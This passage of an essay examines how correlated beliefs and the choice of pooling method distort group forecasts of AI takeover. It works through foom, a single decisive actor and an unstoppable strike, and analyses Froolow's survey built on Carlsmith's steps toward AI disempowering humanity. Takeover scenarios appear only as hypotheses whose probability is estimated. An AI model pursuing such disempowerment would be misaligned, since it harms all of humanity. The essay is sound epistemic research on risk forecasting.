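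Arguments go through the same filter. A forecaster who puts the chance of AI doom at about 10% has complained that a small, able community has spent years developing the case for danger, while no comparable group has worked on the case against. Neuroscientists or engineers who think the idea is silly don't usually spend years refuting it. Other forecasters have compared this to religious apologetics, where full-time apologists have an answer ready for every common objection and so tend to win arguments with people who have thought about the subject only briefly.

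This weakens a method that the philosopher Alvin Goldman offers in *Experts* (2001) to people who can't judge the evidence themselves. They can watch two experts debate and notice whether one keeps answering the other's objections without getting an answer back. That is some sign of greater expertise if both sides have prepared equally, but a much weaker one if a hundred people have prepared one side's replies and nobody has prepared the other's. The better-prepared side may still be right, as defenders of evolution were when they compiled long lists of replies to creationists.

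The same forecaster noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI, and suspected that social pressure was the cause. It may be, but the Bay Area is also where newcomers are most likely to meet the people building the most advanced systems.

### Sceptics have habits in common too

Nine of the eleven sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration were superforecasters. They earned that title in tournaments where most questions were resolved within a year or so, and where assuming that things will go on much as before usually works well. That shared habit can produce a shared mistake, even among people whose good records make it sensible to trust them. If a dozen forecasters all expect slow change because slow change is normal, their agreement is little evidence about whether AI is an exception.

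Forecasters can also share more specific methods. The forecaster who worried about selection effects also proposed several ways for colleagues to break the question of AI risk into steps. If they all use the same breakdown and it leaves out a route to disaster, their forecasts will all miss it.

Scepticism can have social causes too. That forecaster had been involved with a rationality camp for teenagers, disliked how parts of the community recruited people, and lowered their own estimate of AI risk partly for that reason. People's behaviour is some evidence of how carefully they reason, but it isn't evidence about recalcitrance or the human cortex.

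AI safety researchers work mostly with each other, but so do AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on present harms such as biased algorithms. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2026) examined who wrote papers together in 6,442 publications on AI safety or AI ethics. They found that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with other ethics researchers. However, ethics researchers are not the same group as takeover sceptics, and people who write papers together don't necessarily think alike. The safety and ethics labels also came from keywords, and about half of the authors with at least two papers had work that matched both sets.

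Money can influence either side. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An engineer whose salary depends on selling AI has a reason to doubt that it could kill everyone, just as a researcher whose grant depends on that danger has a reason to believe in it.

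### Signs that people reason their way there

Yudkowsky, Byrnes and others have shown step by step how someone can get from a view of intelligence to the three beliefs, but most believers may not have got there that way. A few people might have done the reasoning and thousands of others adopted their conclusions, or some people might have believed the conclusions first and found the arguments later.

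People who reached these ideas before the community existed are better evidence, because they could not have picked them up from it. Good published his argument about machines that design better machines in 1965. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in an essay, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, that machines would come closer to dominating people as they became more efficient and worked at a "higher psychological level".

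But Good and Wiener were not entirely independent. During the war Good had worked with Alan Turing, who suggested in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. Good argued that machine intelligence would improve itself rapidly, and Wiener argued that people could lose control of machines, but neither argued that a single project would outrun the rest of the world. People who had read Good and were reading each other added that claim later. So separate discovery supports the first step, from machine intelligence to rapid self-improvement, better than it supports the combination of all three claims.

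How people change their minds is also evidence of where their beliefs came from. After open-source chess programs improved faster than he had expected, Yudkowsky became somewhat less confident that one AI would pull ahead, but he still expected foom. Kokotajlo found that he had confused two kinds of lead and changed his mind about how easily a company could gain a decisive advantage in a soft takeoff. In both cases, a change in one premise affected the belief that depended on it but not others. We would expect this if they had reasoned their way to their beliefs, whereas beliefs adopted as a package would be more likely to change all at once.

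However, these are two of the people others trust, so they are among the most likely to work things out for themselves. Less is known about ordinary readers. Ahmed told Overthink that many people on the edges of the community were sceptical until OpenAI released ChatGPT, then suddenly became very concerned. They might have been responding to what the program could do or to how worried everyone else had become.

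### When a second believer adds evidence

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If we already know the guru's opinion, we learn nothing from hearing that a thousand followers share it. This is true even if the guru, and therefore each follower, is very reliable.

To see why, let X and Y stand for two people each believing some claim H. The strength of their agreement as evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, the probability that they would both believe H if it were true, divided by the probability that they would both believe it if it were false. It splits into two parts:

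$$\frac{P(X,Y \mid H)}{P(X,Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

The first fraction is what we learn from the first believer, and the second is what the second believer adds. If the second believer is just as likely to agree with the first when H is false as when it is true, the second fraction is 1 and their agreement adds nothing. Goldman points out that this can happen even when the second believer doesn't follow the first slavishly. Someone who agrees only 40% of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same whether H is true or false.

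Suppose a person has a 0.8 probability of believing H if H is true and a 0.4 probability if H is false, and that we start with even odds on H.

| Who believes H | Probability if H is true | Probability if H is false | Likelihood ratio | Resulting probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 67% |
| Two independent people | 0.64 | 0.16 | 4 | 80% |
| Two people, the second copying the first 70% of the time | 0.752 | 0.328 | About 2.3 | 70% |
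| Two people, the second always copying | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 67% |

In the third row, the second person copies the first with probability 0.7 and otherwise thinks independently. If the first person believes H, the second also believes it with probability 0.94 when H is true (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8) and 0.82 when H is false (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4). The second person's belief therefore multiplies the odds of H by only about 1.15, while an independent person's belief would double them.

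The difference gets much larger in a group. Ten independent believers would multiply the odds by 1,024. A leader and nine followers who each copy the leader 70% of the time would multiply them by about 7.

A follower who rejects H when the leader accepts it can't have copied the leader, so their opinion counts in full. It divides the odds of H by three (0.6 ÷ 0.2), and it takes about eight agreeing followers to cancel it out. By this reasoning, Christiano's disagreement with Yudkowsky is much stronger evidence than another reader's agreement with Yudkowsky would be. The calculation assumes that nobody disagrees just to stand out.

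People don't seem to make this adjustment naturally. In one experiment, participants who were asked directly could tell which sources depended on each other, but they mostly gave dependent evidence as much weight as independent evidence.

### Copying with care

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objected in 2013 that dependent opinions often add support. Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, explains her argument with an example in which Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If Chad checks the answer first, his agreement is evidence that it passed his check. If he only considers whether Beth is good at logic, his agreement is still evidence that she seemed reliable to him. Lackey accepts that his agreement would add no support if he copied blindly, but she thinks this is because blind copying is irrational, so no special rule about dependence is needed.

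Barnett replies that a student who checks an answer might have rejected it, so the student's opinion is partly independent. On this account, the weight of the agreement depends on whether an outsider could have predicted it. If the outsider could have been certain that Chad would agree with Beth, Chad's agreement adds no evidence.

Checking can add quite a lot. Suppose Beth is right five times out of six, and Chad finds and corrects half of her mistakes without ever spoiling a correct answer. If they end up with the same answer, the probability that it is right is 10/11, or about 91%, compared with 83% for Beth's answer alone. But this works only if we would hear about the mistakes. If everyone who finds a flaw in the case for foom quietly leaves the field, everyone who remains will agree with the case, whether it is good or bad.

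Barnett also describes someone who asks three reliable friends and adopts the majority's answer. This person may well be more reliable than any of the friends, but their answer adds nothing for somebody who already knows what all three think. Similarly, a forum user who averages the dates given by Cotra, Kokotajlo and Christiano is forming an opinion sensibly, but other people have little reason to count it as a fourth forecast.

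### Many people with one argument

Forecasters who reason their way to the same beliefs should not always count separately, even if they haven't copied one another. In Barnett's example, millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, and one person judges it by its head movements. Each method is right 90% of the time, and everyone applies their method correctly. If the millions say that a chicken is male and the one person says that it is female, an outsider should consider the two equally likely. This holds whether the millions taught each other the method or each discovered it alone.

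If a thousand people all infer foom from the short human genome and the uniform cortex, they are in much the same position as the millions. Real people make mistakes when they apply an argument, so a second person who checks it carefully provides some assurance that the steps follow. But their agreement helps little if they share a false premise. Shared reasoning can therefore reduce the number of independent opinions as much as copying does.

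Byrnes expects a fast takeoff because he thinks little research will remain, while *AI 2027* predicts one because AI does an enormous amount of research quickly. If the cortex turned out to be more complicated than Byrnes thinks, his argument would be weaker but the other would be mostly unaffected. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between two people who both rely on his view of the cortex, although Byrnes and *AI 2027* still draw on much of the same reading.

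Shared reasoning has the practical advantage of leaving an argument that others can examine. Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* uses the example of a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery. If we know only that it is night, there is a 9% chance that the pavement is slippery. If we also know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and knowing that it is night adds nothing. Similarly, an expert's belief is evidence that there are good reasons for it, but it adds little once we have examined all those reasons. If people have only copied a belief, we have to go back to whoever started it to assess it.

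Most readers can't examine all the reasons for the compact view, which come from neuroscience, computer science and economics. Goldman calls such claims "esoteric" because outsiders can't tell whether they are true. But a reader can ask different specialists about different steps. A neuroscientist who has never thought about AI takeover can say whether the cortex looks like a single learning algorithm, and an economist can say how quickly companies usually copy each other. Their answers are useful partly because they had no reason to adopt the whole argument.

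### How to tell the explanations apart

The two explanations predict different results in a few places.

| Observation | If people reason from the compact view | If people take over a package |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes their mind about intelligence but stays in the community | Beliefs that depended on the old view change too | The three beliefs mostly stay the same |
| A trusted figure changes position without giving reasons | Most people keep their beliefs | Many people follow |
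| People who think about AI but have no contact with the community | The three beliefs still correlate | The correlation is much weaker |
| Opinions common in the community but unrelated to intelligence, such as views on animal welfare | Little correlation with foom | People who hold them are also more likely to expect foom |

Surveying the same people repeatedly would be the most useful test. If somebody gives up the compact view in March and becomes less confident in foom by June, that suggests reasoning links the two beliefs, especially if they had already named the compact view as their main reason for believing in foom. If they give up all three beliefs soon after changing jobs or friends, that suggests a social origin. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could look for such changes if it added questions about the nature of intelligence and about whom its members trust.

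People outside the community are hard to study because those who have never thought about takeoff will answer partly at random, which weakens every correlation. A low correlation among outsiders could mean that the community creates the pattern, or just that most outsiders haven't worked out how their views on these questions bear on each other. Researchers could look for people who have thought hard about AI in other settings, such as neuroscientists or AI engineers in countries where few people read these forums.

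An experiment could test the two influences directly. Researchers could give one group new evidence that intelligence is complicated, tell another that a respected figure no longer expects foom, and then ask both about winners and defences, which neither message mentions. The messages would need to be more persuasive than the short passages Field used. Courses and fellowships in AI safety offer a stronger test. If organisers chose some participants by lottery from equally qualified applicants, researchers could return a year later and compare the views of those who got in with the views of those who didn't. A course teaches arguments as well as introducing people to each other, so researchers should also ask about a subject it never covers, such as animal welfare.

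## What happens when forecasts are multiplied from steps that people's views link

A link between people's beliefs, whatever its cause, can distort a group forecast built one step at a time. A fast takeover has three natural steps: foom happens, it leaves a single decisive actor, and that actor makes an unstoppable strike. A researcher might ask everyone for the probability of each step given the ones before it, average the answers to each question, and multiply the three averages. The product can be several times lower or higher than the average of the members' own probabilities for the whole scenario.

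### Two camps and three steps

Suppose each person gives a probability p to foom, and a probability q to a single decisive actor if foom happens. That person's probability of both is pq. With a bar for the average over the group,

$$\overline{pq} = \bar{p}\,\bar{q} + \operatorname{cov}(p,q), \qquad \operatorname{cov}(p,q) = \overline{(p-\bar{p})(q-\bar{q})}$$

The last term, the *covariance*, is positive if people who give a high answer to one question tend to give a high answer to the other, and negative if they tend to give a low one. Multiplying the averages leaves this term out.

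Now take a group that splits equally into believers and doubters.

| | Foom | Single actor, given foom | Unstoppable strike, given both | Whole scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| Doubters | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.365 |

The three step averages multiply to 0.125, about a third of the whole forecasts' average of 0.365. Each of the three pairs of steps has a covariance of 0.16 (0.4 × 0.4), which is multiplied by the remaining step's average of 0.5, so the missing amount is 3 × 0.5 × 0.16, or 0.24. The proportional gap widens with more steps. With six such steps, the whole forecasts average 0.266, while the step averages multiply to 0.016.

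Asking for conditional probabilities keeps each person's own product coherent, but the group's averages still need to be reweighted after each step. The believers gave foom a probability of 0.9 and the doubters gave it 0.1, so if foom happens, the group has reason to trust the believers nine times as much. With those weights, the group's probability of a single actor is 0.82 instead of 0.5. If a single actor then emerges, the weights become 81 to 1 and the probability of a strike is 0.89. The product of the three probabilities is 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 0.365.

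In *Groupthink*, Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) defend the principle behind this adjustment, which is that when a group learns something, it should adopt the probabilities it had already assigned conditional on learning it. They extend to groups a standard argument that people who revise their probabilities wrongly can end up accepting bets that guarantee a loss. A group that keeps equal weights after foom violates this principle, because its earlier forecasts implied 0.82 and it now says 0.5.

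Conditional questions remove one kind of link. In an earlier example, everyone gave a single actor an 80% chance if foom happened, but half the forecasters gave foom 50% and the other half 5%. Their overall beliefs in foom and a single actor correlate, but q is the same for everyone, so the covariance is zero. Multiplying the average forecasts and averaging each person's product both give 22% for foom with a single actor. So multiplying averages is safe if people's beliefs cluster only because they all reason from speed to concentration, but not if a common cause, such as the compact view, also raises or lowers their conditional answers.

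Multiplying the averages can also give a forecast that is too high. Suppose three people each give 0.9 to two of the steps and 0.1 to the third, but each doubts a different step. One doubts foom, another doubts that it would leave a single actor, and the last doubts that a strike would succeed. Each person gives the whole scenario 0.081, but the average for every step is about 0.633, and the product of those averages is 0.254, more than three times what anyone in the group believes. A panel made up of people with off-diagonal positions could produce this result.

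### Independence that averaging destroys

By the same arithmetic, the linear pool can imply a link between events that every forecaster considers unrelated, even when nobody multiplies the pooled probabilities. In the earlier example, the pessimist gives 70% each to a cold winter in Norway and the fall of a government in Peru, and the optimist gives each 30%. Because both consider the events unrelated, the pessimist gives 49% to both happening and the optimist gives 9%. The averages are 50% for each event and 29% for both. The pooled forecast therefore implies that a cold winter in Norway raises the chance of the Peruvian government's fall from 50% to 58%, which neither forecaster believes.

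Robert Laddaga objected to averaging on these grounds in 1977, because he thought theory usually settles in advance which events are independent. Lehrer and Wagner (1983), in *Probability amalgamation and the independence issue*, replied that the alternatives are worse. They consider rules for combining people's probabilities for three or more mutually exclusive outcomes. If the group's probability for each outcome depends only on its members' probabilities for that outcome, and is zero whenever all of theirs are zero, the rule must be a weighted average. If the rule must also keep events independent whenever every member thinks they are, one person has to get all the weight.

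Their proof works with a race between three horses. One person gives the horses probabilities of 0, ½ and ½, and everyone else gives them ½, ½ and 0. Consider the claims "the first or second horse wins" and "the second or third horse wins". Everybody is certain of one claim and gives the other ½, and both claims are true only if the second horse wins, which everybody also gives ½. So everybody treats the claims as independent. If the first person has weight w, the group can agree only if

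$$\left(1-\frac{w}{2}\right)\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{w}{2}\right) = \frac{1}{2}$$

which holds when w is 0 or 1 and never in between. With equal weights for two people, the left side is 9/16.

Lehrer and Wagner therefore drop the requirement. Someone betting on horses doesn't care whether those two claims are independent, and Lehrer and Wagner think most independence of this kind is a numerical coincidence. They make an exception for cases such as repeated trials, where independence is part of the theory. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys the many other requirements and methods that statisticians had proposed. *Further evidence against independence preservation in expert judgement synthesis* (Genest and Wagner, 1987) argues against the independence requirement again.

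A related theorem by Norman Dalkey applies more closely to the takeover forecasts. Dalkey assumed that a group combines all its probabilities, including conditional ones, with the same formula, and showed that the results are consistent only under a dictatorship, where the group adopts one member's probabilities. If the two camps average their answers on foom, on a single actor given foom, and on both together, they get 0.5, 0.5 and 0.41, which is inconsistent because the first two multiply to 0.25. *On the Aggregation of Individual Probability Estimates* (1981) rejects Dalkey's assumption as unreasonable, since the right way to combine estimates may depend on the event. In practice, a researcher has to choose whether to average the steps or the whole forecasts, and derive the other figure from the averages.

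### When majorities contradict themselves

The same problem is starker with yes-or-no votes. Suppose three people vote on two premises and on the conclusion that follows if both are true.

| | Will foom happen? | Would foom leave a single actor? | Will foom happen and leave a single actor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

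Each member's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A report that gave only the votes on the premises would suggest that the panel predicts a single winner, although two of its three members don't.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure that treats all people alike and all questions alike can guarantee a complete and consistent group judgement on connected questions, even when each person's judgements are consistent.

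The conflict is less severe with probabilities than with yes-or-no judgements. If we replace each yes with 0.9 and each no with 0.1, the average of the three products is 0.33 and the product of the averages is 0.40. These results differ, but neither is absurd. According to *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, similar requirements lead to weighted averages when a group combines probabilities and to a dictatorship when it combines yes-or-no judgements.

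Dietrich and List (2013) suggest that when some events are "basic" and others "derivative", a group could pool its probabilities for the basic ones first and let these constrain the rest. Starting with the premises in this way makes sense if people know more about them than about the conclusion. But the pooled probabilities can still leave a wide range for the conclusion. If the group gives each of two events a probability of 0.5, the probability of both could be anything from 0 to 0.5. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.25, which is correct only if the events are independent.

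### The case of "Dissolving AI Risk"

A survey of AI risk shows how much these choices can matter. The health economist Froolow argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) that most people overestimate the danger from an out-of-control AI. The essay was written for a contest that the Future Fund, a philanthropy, held on its estimates of AI risk. The fund had estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if advanced AI is invented.

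The essay builds on a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who multiplied the probabilities of six steps to get about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He later raised this to about 10%. Froolow replaced Carlsmith's first step, that advanced AI becomes feasible, with the step that nobody deliberately orders the AI to do something catastrophic, because the invention of AI was a premise of the contest. Forty-two readers of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and Scott Alexander's blog answered the survey, and 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert.

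| Step, given the steps before it | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use advanced AI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI that still looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
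| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Average of direct answers about the whole | 23.2% | 39.1% |

These averages pool the forecasts in log-odds. Experts and other respondents differ clearly on only one step, whether anyone could stop a misbehaving AI, so they don't resemble the two camps that disagree about everything.

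Froolow then used a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord applied to the Drake equation in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). The equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and how long a civilisation lasts. Sandberg and his colleagues collected published estimates of each factor, then repeatedly drew one at random for each and multiplied them. About 30% of the results were below one civilisation, so an empty galaxy should not be very surprising.

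The method combines one author's view of stars with another's view of the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues mention the common complaint that the equation's results depend heavily on whether the author is an optimist or a pessimist, but drawing each factor at random discards that pattern. Their main calculations treat the factors as uncorrelated. They also checked physical links, such as life spreading between planets, and found a modest effect, but that check doesn't measure the effect of an author's optimism or pessimism.

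Froolow made 5,000 mixed forecasts by taking each of the six answers from a randomly chosen respondent. About half were below 3%, and about one in twenty were 50% or higher. Pooling their log-odds gave 1.6%. Low answers have so much influence because high answers on other steps can't offset them. If one step has a 10% chance, the whole scenario has at most a 10% chance.

Critics disputed the use of 1.6% as a probability of catastrophe. One pointed out that 7.6% of the mixed forecasts gave a risk above 35%. If those forecasts represent possible worlds with those chances, they alone put the overall risk above 2.6% (0.076 × 0.35). If a coin toss decides between a 3% risk and a 33% risk, the overall risk is the average, 18%. This differs from Alexander's example for the Drake equation, in which a coin toss decides between ten billion civilisations and none, and the average of five billion is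 a useless guide to what we should see. Froolow cared more about the spread of the forecasts than about any average, and argued that people should prepare differently for low-risk and high-risk worlds.

The choice of average is separate from the choice to mix different people's answers across steps, although the discussion sometimes confused the two. In one reader's example, Aida gives each of six steps 10% and Bjorn gives each 99%, so their overall forecasts are one in a million and 94%. The reader contrasted 47%, the arithmetic average of those two forecasts (a linear pool), with 0.4%, the result of averaging their log-odds (a log-odds pool). Neither figure involves mixing, because each person's answers are multiplied together before the forecasts are averaged. Mixing the answers and taking the arithmetic average gives about 2.6%.

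### How much the mixing changed

At another reader's suggestion, Froolow multiplied each respondent's own six answers and compared the results with the mixed forecasts.

| | Log-odds pool | Arithmetic average |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between people | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Each person's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

The right-hand column follows from the covariance identity. With enough random draws, the arithmetic average of the mixed forecasts must equal the product of the arithmetic averages for the six steps. After a reader pointed this out, Froolow calculated that product and got 9.7%. Apart from a small discrepancy due to missing answers, the remaining 7.6 percentage points of the 17.3% arise because the same people tend to give high answers to several steps. Mixing alone therefore moved the group from slightly above the Future Fund's estimate to well below it.

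Froolow thought that the link between answers might be lowering the result by about half, "give or take", and that this mattered little when the uncertainty covered a factor of ten or more. That is a fair defence of a rough estimate. It is less convincing if the result is judged by the log-odds column, because the link hardly affects that kind of average. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the average of a sum doesn't depend on who supplied which part. If Froolow had used the geometric mean of the probabilities, mixing answers from different people would have changed nothing. The geometric mean of odds behaves almost the same way when probabilities are small. In the example of the two camps with three steps, mixing cuts the arithmetic average from 36.5% to 12.5%, but the log-odds pool only from 4.9% to 3.2%.

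Froolow also published a matrix of correlations between the six answers. It had more statistically significant correlations than chance would explain, and most of them involved the alignment step. More were positive than negative, which Froolow accepted as some evidence for a "general factor of optimism", a tendency to be hopeful or gloomy about every step. Froolow still considered independence a reasonable assumption. In a separate test that merged some of the steps, very low forecasts became somewhat less common and the log-odds pool barely changed.

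A matrix like this can easily understate the problem. With 42 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.3 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose six steps each have an average answer of 70% and a standard deviation of 25 points, and every pair correlates at 0.2. Most of the 15 correlations would probably not be significant, but together they would add about 4.5 percentage points to the product of the averages, which is 11.8%.

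Froolow also reported figures that show the clustering more directly. Five respondents gave exactly one answer below 10%, two gave two such answers, two gave three, and one gave four. Ten people, or 24% of the group, therefore gave all 19 of the very low answers. If chance had scattered those 19 among all 252 answers, we would expect at least 37% of people to have one or more, and fewer than one person to have three or more. Mixing scatters the answers this way, so it produces more forecasts with a very low step than the respondents did. It therefore exaggerates the share of low-risk worlds, the finding Froolow most wanted to emphasise.

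Even so, a few very low answers did more to produce the 1.6% than the link between steps did. When Froolow removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, the log-odds pool of the mixed forecasts rose to about 7%.

The division into steps also made a large difference. Pooled by log-odds, respondents' direct answers about the whole scenario gave 23.2%, ten times the 2.3% from multiplying each person's own steps. A few people with several very low answers pull the smaller figure down a lot, so the typical respondent was probably less inconsistent than the gap suggests. Froolow attributes the gap to people overestimating the probability of long chains of events because they don't notice how quickly the probabilities shrink. Critics replied that people hesitate to give any single step a probability near 100%, so the more steps a researcher adds, the lower the product gets. Someone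 with no opinion might also answer 50% for each of six steps, and those answers multiply to 1.6%.

### Structure of the world or shared error

The reader who proposed the check also asked whether forecasts should keep the link between people's answers. They should if the link reflects the structure of the situation, but if it mostly reflects mistakes in reasoning, mixing people's answers is a way to remove it.

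The right way to combine the two camps' forecasts depends on why each camp's answers are linked. Suppose that their answers of 0.9 and 0.1 to each of the three steps come from rival theories of intelligence, one of which is correct. The scenario then has a probability of either 0.729 or 0.001, and someone who can't tell which theory is right should average the two and say 0.365. Averaging each step before multiplying would include impossible worlds in which intelligence is compact when the question is about foom and complicated when the question is about rivals. Suppose instead that the true probability of each step is 0.5, and that temperament pushes all of a person's answers up or down by 0.4. The right answer is then 0.125, which is the product of the averages, and the average of the whole forecasts would be almost three times too high.

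The best reason to keep the link is that one unknown fact can affect several steps. If AI turned out to be very good at most things but never overwhelmingly powerful, companies would have less incentive to use it, it would do less damage when it misbehaved, and it would be easier to stop. So the more strongly someone expects overwhelming power, the higher their answers to all those questions should be. Reasoning from one step to the next can't explain this pattern by itself, because respondents judged each step assuming the earlier ones had happened. The correlations with the alignment step also make sense, since how hard an AI is to align affects what it will do later.

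Other evidence suggests that error links people's answers. General pessimism may raise every answer a person gives, as suggested by the experts' extra worry about nuclear weapons in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. Some people may also decide how worried they are overall and then choose six answers to match. Froolow noticed that respondents understood "alignment" in different ways, so a person's reading of that word could have shifted more than one answer.

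Mixing can only remove errors that differ between people and roughly cancel out. If everybody doubles the probability of all six steps, the product is 64 times too high whether or not anyone mixes the answers. Such an error wouldn't show up as a correlation. Neither method would remove a mistaken premise that the whole community had picked up from the same few books.

For Froolow's survey, a reader who considered the two interpretations equally likely would average 9.7% and 17.3% to get about 13.5%. Steps that resolve early would provide better evidence. If the people who were right about the incentives to use AI also turn out to be right about how often it misbehaves, their answers probably share some real insight, and forecasters should give them more weight on later steps. Researchers could also ask the same respondents about dangers unrelated to AI, such as asteroids, and see how much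 of the correlation remains among people who are equally gloomy about those.

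## Ways to combine forecasts from people who share a source of belief

A group that keeps each person's answers together still has to combine its members' forecasts of the whole scenario into one. Suppose half the members are believers who give a fast takeover a probability of 0.729, and half are doubters who give it 0.001, as in the earlier example.

The linear pool averages people's probabilities and the log-odds pool averages their log odds, and either can give some people more weight than others. If person i gives a probability pᵢ and has weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, then

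$$p_{\text{linear}} = \sum_i w_i\,p_i, \qquad \frac{p_{\text{log}}}{1-p_{\text{log}}} = \prod_i \left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{w_i}$$

The believers' odds are about 2.7:1 and the doubters' are 1:999.

| Weight on the believers | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.7% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 36.5% | 4.9% |
| 80% | 58.3% | 35.7% |

The linear pool hardly depends on how small the low forecasts are. If the doubters lowered their forecasts from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand, the equally weighted linear pool would stay at 36.5%, but the log-odds pool would fall from 4.9% to 0.5%. The median also gives no compromise between the two groups, since it is 0.1% if 51 of 100 people are doubters and 72.9% if 51 are believers.

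### Averaging probabilities or log odds

One forecasting researcher recommends the log-odds pool by default, partly because it gives confident forecasts more influence than the linear pool does. If an insider says one in ten thousand and an outsider says one in ten, the insider may know something the outsider doesn't, but the insider's confidence has little effect on the linear pool's result.

The log-odds pool also gives the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose everyone learns something that is four times as likely if a takeover is coming as if it isn't. The log-odds pool rises from 4.9% to 17% in either order. With the linear pool, updating the pooled 36.5% gives 70%, but pooling the updated forecasts with equal weights gives 46%.

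Critics reply that the weights should shift towards the believers, as they did after foom in the step-by-step forecast. If the evidence is 80% likely when a takeover is coming and 20% likely when it isn't, the believers' weight rises from 50% to 76%, and the linear pool gives 70% whether the forecasts are updated before or after pooling.

The log-odds pool has done well in practice. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a method based on log odds on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events from more than 1,300 experts. It beat several widely used alternatives. Another comparison used 847 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus and measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Lower is better, and the log-odds pool scored 0.116 against 0.122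 for the linear pool. Giving recent forecasts more weight made a bigger difference than the choice between the two pools, since the log-odds pool scored 0.130 without it. We can't learn much from these results about a question on which informed people differ by a factor of several hundred.

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The log-odds pool gives 3.2% and the linear pool 5.5%. As in the earlier coin-toss example, the linear pool is correct if each expert is equally likely to be the one who is right.

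A philosopher who often prefers the linear pool makes a similar point about decisions. Suppose you can choose between a certain prize worth 10 and a gamble on a prize worth 500. One expert puts the chance of winning the gamble at 10%, and another puts it at 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 under the linear pool and about 5 under the log-odds pool. If the second expert said one in a billion, the log-odds pool would make the gamble worth less than the certain 10 even if its prize were 500,000. If that expert said zero, the pooled probability would also be zero, despite the first expert's 10%.

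Sometimes neither rule is right. If those two experts were estimating the annual chance that an institution will fail, one would expect it to last 10 years and the other 1,000. Someone who thought each equally likely to be right should expect 505 years, but the linear pool implies about 20 and the log-odds pool about 100. It's safer to work out what each forecast means for the decision, then average the results.

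The researcher who recommends pooling log odds accepts that the linear pool is correct when forecasts come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions. Pooling log odds suits people who have each weighed all the evidence, including the chance that their own theory is wrong.

The two camps look more like rival models. A doubter who gave the compact view even a 1% chance, and accepted the believers' forecast if that view is true, would have to put the probability of takeover at 0.7% or more. A doubter who forecasts 0.1% is therefore either leaving out the possibility that the believers are right about intelligence or treating it as almost negligible. If the doubter has left it out, a linear pool with a weight for each theory is the right way to include it.

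### What a crowd is worth

Neither pool accounts for how many separate opinions there are. If all the forecasts are the same, both pools give that forecast, whether it came from one person or a thousand.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much a group of numerical estimates is worth when the errors are correlated. Suppose each of n people makes an error with variance σ², and any two people's errors correlate at ρ. The error of their average then has a variance of

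$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}{n}$$

With m independent people it would be σ²/m. The two are equal when

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Twenty people whose errors correlate at 0.6 are therefore worth about 1.6 independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | 5 people | 20 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

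However large the group, it can never be worth more than 1/ρ people. Clemen and Winkler call such limits "remarkably low".

Adding a forecaster from a different community helps much more than adding another from the same one. Suppose errors correlate at 0.6 within each of two communities but only at 0.1 between them. Two people, one from each community, are then worth about 1.8 independent opinions, which is more than a thousand people from a single community are worth. Ten people from each are worth about 2.7.

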